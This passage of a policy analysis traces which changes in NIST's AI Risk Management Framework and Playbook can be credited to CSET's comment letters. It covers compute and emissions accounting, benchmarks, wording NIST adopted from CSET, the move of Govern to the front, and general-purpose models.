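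The company that uses less energy can still emit more carbon dioxide, depending on its electricity supply. If the company with old chips buys power that emits 0.1 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, its run emits 500 kg. If the other company's power emits 0.6 kg per kilowatt-hour, its run emits 600 kg, although it uses a fifth of the energy. Salesforce, a business software company that reports environmental figures for its models, likewise says that estimates must account for hardware, region and the stage of the model's life.

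FLOPs suit CSET's other purpose better because the count for a given training run does not depend on chip efficiency. A company can therefore use FLOPs to compare the scale of its projects over several years.

NIST's guidance on environmental impact in the Playbook suggests tracking energy use, water use and greenhouse gas emissions, setting acceptable levels for each, and estimating emissions with a carbon calculator or something similar. NIST did not adopt compute accounting in this guidance. The indicators it suggests measure environmental impact more directly than FLOPs, but two companies' figures may not be comparable because NIST lets each organisation choose its own method.

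Measurements of AI's environmental impact are still hard to compare. The United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU (2025), found that standards for measuring it were at an early stage. Methods varied, data had gaps, and assessments relied heavily on estimates and often overlooked the impact of making the hardware. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (February 2026) gives an update on efforts to coordinate the work of three international standards bodies.

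The Federation of American Scientists has recommended that Congress direct the Department of Energy and NIST to collect uniform data on AI's energy use nationwide. CSET wanted organisations to do roughly the same across their own projects.

### Benchmarks and the Playbook

When NIST released the first version of the Playbook in August 2022, it asked commenters whether the guidance was actionable. CSET replied that it was not actionable enough and gave MAP 2.1 as an example. That outcome called for an organisation to define the specific task its system will support and the methods for performing it. NIST suggested that organisations "define and document" the system's learning tasks, with known assumptions and limitations. CSET said this mostly restated the outcome.

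CSET then sketched a possible action, in which an organisation would determine, define and document the task, perhaps by picking it from an existing list of AI tasks, and then do the same for the method. The hospital could pick "image classification" from such a list instead of writing its own description. CSET added that most of the documentation questions in the MAP 2.1 entry were about whether, or how far, an organisation had done something. It considered them useful, but they did not explain how to do it.

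CSET wanted Playbook readers to be able to see a whole category or function in one place, instead of having to click through one outcome at a time. It also thought documentation should be one of the actions instead of having its own tab.

NIST partly met these requests. The Measure chapter now presents the whole function on one page, but NIST still separates suggested actions from documentation. The advice is uneven. For checking whether data are representative, NIST lists methods a team can start with, such as investigating known failure modes and running traditional bias tests. Elsewhere it suggests that organisations "identify testing procedures and metrics to demonstrate AI system trustworthiness", which does little more than restate the outcome.

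*Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), presents the Measure function as a source of actionable instructions for companies. This suggests that CSET's criticism of the early Playbook would be too harsh if applied to the finished guidance. But EPIC had to distil those instructions from NIST's text, which gives CSET's complaint some support.

CSET also suggested that NIST offer sample benchmarks, shared tests that would let organisations put their own system's performance in context. The first Playbook covered only Govern and Map, and benchmarks belonged mainly in the chapters not yet published. In the Measure chapter, NIST mentions public benchmarks as one way to check whether data are representative, but does not name any.

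NIST's aim of being non-prescriptive is a weak reason to leave out sample benchmarks or worked examples, since these do not oblige anyone to do anything. Another of NIST's ten attributes was that the framework should offer metrics for AI risk. In version 1.0, NIST gave a better reason to hesitate: experts did not agree on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and people can oversimplify or game existing measures. Developers might well train their systems to pass any benchmark that NIST recommended, even one it called only a sample.

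NIST left this work for later. Its roadmap for the framework lists developing benchmarks, testbeds and standardised methods for evaluating AI risks and trustworthiness among its top priorities. The item is still on the list while NIST revises version 1.0, and NIST plans to update the Playbook only after that revision is finished.

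## Which changes in the final framework can be traced to CSET?

NIST did not promise to explain its edits, so crediting CSET with a change depends mainly on comparing texts. The evidence is good when a passage was missing before CSET commented and present afterwards, and stronger when the wording is distinctive. It is weaker when others asked for the same change or NIST was already moving toward it.

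Suppose NIST had an 80% chance of making some change without CSET's letter and a 90% chance with it. In 100 such cases with the letter, NIST would make the change 90 times, and in 80 of those it would have made it anyway. If the change appears in the final framework, the chance that the letter made the difference is therefore 10 in 90, or about 11%. For an unusual sentence that NIST would almost never have written without the letter, the same calculation gives a chance close to 100%.

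### Three matching sentences

In its September 2022 letter, CSET proposed exact wording for three passages. All three appear in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* with little or no editing, and none of the new wording was in the second draft.

| Subject | Second draft, August 2022 | Wording CSET proposed | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human bias | Covers how people perceive a system's information | Adds "how humans think about the purpose and function of an AI system" | "how humans think about purposes and functions of an AI system" |
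| Boards and senior leaders | "among the parties responsible for AI governance" | Adds "concerned with the impact and sustainability of the organization as a whole" | Same words |
| Maintenance | No entry | "more frequent maintenance and triggers for conducting corrective maintenance" | Same words |

The maintenance sentence is the best evidence of CSET's influence. NIST copied all twenty words into its appendix on how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software, including the slightly awkward claim that AI systems require "triggers". The sentence attributes the extra maintenance to drift, a change in conditions from those a system learned from. If a hospital buys new scanners, its scan-reading software receives images unlike those in its training data. If doctors change their definition of an urgent case, the right answer for the same image changes. A trigger might be a rule that staff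 retrain the software whenever it finds fewer than 85% of known tumours in a monthly test.

NIST warned in the second draft that training data could become stale, but it did not conclude that AI systems would therefore need upkeep. The list of AI-specific risks grew from ten entries to fourteen in version 1.0, and CSET supplied one of the four additions.

NIST changed only the opening of CSET's sentence on boards, from "They" to "These actors", and put the sentence at the end of a new entry headed "Governance and Oversight". Avanade had asked, in its notes on the second draft, where "governance and oversight" fitted among the actors. NIST may well have combined CSET's suggestion with Avanade's, although Avanade's phrase is too common to prove it.

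NIST edited CSET's wording more in the passage on bias. It changed "human biases" to "human-cognitive biases", made two nouns plural and dropped a "Therefore". But it adopted CSET's list of the stages at which bias occurs ("design, implementation, operation, and maintenance") and deleted a sentence about biases being implicit, as CSET had.

The second draft described human bias as a matter of how people interpret a system's information. CSET's addition extends this to mistaken ideas about the system itself. For example, radiologists might read every tumour score correctly but stop checking for fractures because they wrongly assume the software looks for those too.

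Another of the roughly seventy-five commenters on the second draft could have sent NIST one of these sentences, especially if groups coordinated their letters, but commenters writing independently are unlikely to have produced all three. The wording can therefore be traced to CSET with some confidence. However, all three passages are explanatory text rather than outcomes in the Core, which are what organisations work through.

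Two smaller edits also fit CSET's September letter. CSET had pointed out that "it" could refer to either resilience or robustness in a sentence comparing the two. NIST rewrote the sentence to refer clearly to resilience. CSET had also complained that the lifecycle stages in an appendix did not match those in the main diagram. NIST kept both sets of names but explained in the appendix how they correspond. These edits are weaker evidence of CSET's influence because a careful copy editor could have found either problem.

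### NIST's quotation of CSET

NIST chose CSET's proposal on incident reporting as the first illustrative quotation in its summary of the RFI responses. This is good evidence that NIST's staff read the 2021 filing, but much weaker evidence that CSET gave them the idea, because an illustrative quotation usually represents a view that several respondents share.

At least one other respondent made a request like CSET's. CSET (2021) asked for standard incident templates "which AI developers could voluntarily adopt". In the same round, UC Berkeley researchers asked for standard templates "that AI developers could adopt voluntarily". Both groups made the request under the fifth of the RFI's twelve topics, and under the ninth both wanted the framework's attributes to reflect usability. They may have compared drafts. If NIST had written the templates, readers could not have told from the text which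 group to credit.

Matching text can also come from a common source. The form attached by UC Berkeley (2021) has the same stray header as CSET's, including the wrong date and "IDSA". The two groups are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, so it was probably in the template that NIST gave respondents.

### The five improvements CSET listed

CSET opened its September 2022 letter by listing five changes in the second draft that it said were "aligned with CSET's recommendations". That wording does not mean the recommendations caused the changes. CSET had sent only one earlier letter on a full draft, in April, and that letter is better evidence for some items on the list than for others.

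| Improvement CSET listed | CSET's request in April | What NIST had already written |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller account of the audience, tied to lifecycle stages | Define "stakeholder"; split the general public into two groups | Four audience groups in the initial draft |
| Definition of risk, including "positive" risk | Distinguish risk from impact; discuss positive risk | Nearly the same definition in the concept paper |
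| Discussion of challenges | More detail on small and medium-sized organisations | A section on challenges in the initial draft |
| Clearer sequence of functions, with Govern first | Nothing on the order | A reason for listing Govern last, in the concept paper |
| Roles of different groups, especially in Map | Explain what each audience does in Map | A call for a diverse Map team, including outsiders, in the concept paper |

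The last item is the closest match. CSET had asked what role the audiences play in Map, and in the second draft NIST explained why organisations need outside views at that stage. Outsiders can, for example, check a team's assumptions about where people will use a system. But NIST had wanted outsiders involved since the concept paper, so CSET at most encouraged it to elaborate.

In its December 2021 concept paper, NIST defined risk as a composite of an event's probability and its consequences, which could be good or bad. In the initial draft, NIST narrowed this to the extent to which something is "negatively influenced" by a potential event, although it added that some risks can be positive. CSET asked for a more nuanced discussion. NIST then restored the concept paper's definition almost word for word and added the magnitude of the consequences. CSET's letter may have prompted NIST to return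 to its own earlier wording.

CSET got little of what it asked for on challenges. It wanted NIST to explain the particular difficulties that small and medium-sized organisations face, especially in holding people accountable for risk. NIST wrote in the second draft that these organisations may face different challenges depending on their capabilities and resources, which is true of almost any organisation.

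### Why Govern moved to the front

Putting Govern first was the most visible of the five changes, and CSET had not asked for it in writing. In April, CSET listed the functions in NIST's existing order, with Govern last, without objecting. It had left the governance row of its 2021 form blank.

NIST had already acknowledged in the concept paper that Govern could come first. It listed Govern last because it worried that an organisation might govern a system well early on and then let standards slip as the system changed.

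A practical argument for putting Govern first is that a hospital, for example, cannot decide whether to buy scan-reading software until it has settled who is entitled to decide. In the second draft, NIST moved the section on Govern ahead of the others and told most users to begin there. It addressed its earlier worry by describing Govern as a function "infused throughout" the rest. The move was somewhat hasty, since the draft's introduction to the Core still listed Govern last, an error NIST corrected in version 1.0.

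CSET did not recommend the new order in its written comments. It came closest in the April letter, where it wrote that all four functions are continuous and evolving, but that is closer to NIST's reason for the old order than to any argument for the new one. CSET may have recommended the new order at a workshop or in a meeting, which would explain why it put the change on its list.

### Regular updates

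CSET's other requests were about what the framework should cover. In 2021, it asked for regular updates to the framework because research was moving quickly. It argued that guidance written five years earlier would have missed the advances in language processing since 2017.

NIST met this request. In version 1.0, NIST commits to a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028, numbers its versions to distinguish major from minor revisions, and considers comments on the Playbook twice a year. The numbering and the twice-yearly schedule were already in the second draft, but the 2028 date was new.

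CSET deserves little of the credit, however, because NIST would almost certainly have provided for updates without its comments. Congress had required periodic updates before NIST asked for comments. In 2021, the UC Berkeley researchers also asked how often NIST would update the framework, under what conditions and by what criteria, which is closer to what NIST eventually published. The Centre for the Governance of AI (2022) asked NIST to review and update the framework frequently.

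The Berkeley group also had more chances than CSET to press such points. It commented in all four rounds, counting the letter on the initial draft that Barrett (2022) sent on its behalf.

In a more distinctive part of its request, CSET suggested that research trends and information from incident reports could inform the updates. NIST says it will take account of evolving technology, standards and users' experience, but it does not set up a way for incident reports to lead to a revision.

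### General-purpose models

In 2021, CSET also asked NIST not to assume that every AI system has one narrow use. It distinguished risks that depend on the product from risks that come from the underlying model, which it called a "foundation model", using Stanford's term. For example, if a language model tends to invent facts, a legal research tool and a medical chatbot built on it may both invent facts, although the consequences will differ.

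NIST moved in this direction. In the second draft, it warned that the failures of large pre-trained models are hard to predict. In version 1.0, it added that the developer of such a model and the company deploying it may see different risks, which is close to CSET's distinction. It also introduced cross-sectoral profiles, which adapt the framework to a technology or activity common to many industries, and gave the use of large language models as an example.

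The timing suggests another explanation for the late additions. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, between the second draft and version 1.0, and by January NIST had little need of CSET's September 2021 filing to know that general-purpose models mattered. CSET raised the issue early, but that does not show that its comments caused the additions.

The Core still fits narrow systems better than general-purpose ones. In the Map function, NIST asks organisations to document a system's intended purposes, specific users and deployment settings. A hospital can do this for its scan-reading software, but the maker of a general-purpose model can only list broad possibilities.

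### Harm to a whole society

In April 2022, CSET said that NIST had mentioned risks to society without explaining why AI makes them especially relevant. CSET's explanation was that when many organisations use the same system, a single fault can affect a whole society.

Suppose scan-reading software misses one tumour in every 1,000 scans. A hospital that reads 10,000 scans a year will have ten misses, and 2,000 hospitals of that size will have 20,000. Human radiologists make mistakes too, but they are less likely to all make the same one. The software's errors will tend to affect the same kinds of patient everywhere, so someone who seeks a second opinion at another hospital may get the same wrong answer.

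CSET attributed this reasoning to discussion at NIST's first workshop, so NIST had already had the chance to hear it. NIST had also written about inferences that are "rapidly scaled and amplified" in the initial draft, before CSET's letter. In version 1.0, NIST notes that AI can increase the speed and scale of bias and that AI risks can span organisations, but these passages do not include the argument about one widely used system.

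In the same round, the Centre for the Governance of AI made a similar but distinct request for more emphasis on catastrophic risks to society. A fault in widely used software can harm a society through thousands of ordinary mistakes, without any single catastrophe. If NIST had simply written more about societal risk, either group could have claimed credit for the change.

### People affected directly and indirectly

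CSET wanted NIST to divide the "general public" in the initial draft into people whom a system affects directly and people affected by its spillovers. For example, a bank's lending software directly affects the applicants it rejects, and its spillovers may affect shopkeepers in a neighbourhood where few people can borrow.

In the second draft, NIST created a separate group for affected individuals and communities. But it defined the group as people affected "directly or indirectly", which again puts the rejected applicant and the shopkeeper in the same group. It also kept the general public as a separate group and described it as the group most likely to experience AI's impacts directly. Version 1.0 has the same arrangement, so NIST changed the part of the text CSET had criticised without making the distinction CSET wanted.

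### Democratic values and human rights

CSET noted in April that the initial draft did not refer specifically to democratic governance or human rights. It pointed out that the OECD's recommendation on AI mentions both, and that the EU's AI Act mentions democratic values.

NIST took up human rights more clearly than democracy. In version 1.0, NIST calls the framework "rights-preserving" and says that the centre of its lifecycle diagram represents human rights and the well-being of society and the planet. NIST did not make democratic governance a characteristic of trustworthiness or a separate principle.

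The sentence about the diagram was not in the second draft, and CSET did not repeat its request in September. Someone else's comment, or NIST's effort to follow the OECD more closely, may have been the more immediate cause of the addition.

### Other AI systems as actors

In September 2022, CSET asked NIST to consider adding other AI systems to its list of actors. CSET expected that as AI became more common, systems would damage one another or create new safety problems by interacting. For example, two shops might each use software that sets prices slightly above the other's, and the prices would keep rising even though neither owner intended it.

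NIST did not add AI systems to the list, and it had some reason not to. It uses the list to assign tasks and responsibilities, and a company might try to blame the software if the software were also an actor. NIST had already recognised the underlying risk. Both the second draft and version 1.0 say that risks can arise from a system's interactions with other AI systems, but they do not discuss in the same passage how an organisation should test for them.

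### After version 1.0

NIST returned to general-purpose models in April 2024, when it asked for comments on a draft Generative AI Profile, a companion to the framework for systems that produce text, images and other content. Respondents included Amazon, the American Bankers Association and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. The final profile, published in July, does much of what CSET had asked for in 2021, but its direct cause was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required NIST to write a companion resource on generative AI.

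The State Department partly filled the gap on human rights by publishing a risk management profile on AI and human rights, a practical guide for governments, companies and civil society groups. NIST had listed the profile among its framework resources by January 2025.

CSET sent NIST further comments in 2024, and in 2026 it commented on AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. Both filings came after version 1.0, so neither could have influenced it, but NIST could use them in the revision now under way.

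That revision could remove some of the text discussed here. In August 2026, the online edition of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) still carried a notice repeating the White House's instruction to drop references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

None of CSET's three sentences is about those subjects. The one on boards uses "sustainability" to mean the survival of the organisation. The sentence on human bias is more likely to be changed because it is in the section on fairness, which NIST opens with a reference to equality and equity and may therefore rewrite. The environmental wording CSET asked for is at greater risk. It concerns the environment and the planet in general, so NIST could keep it under a narrow reading of "climate change" or delete it under a broad one.
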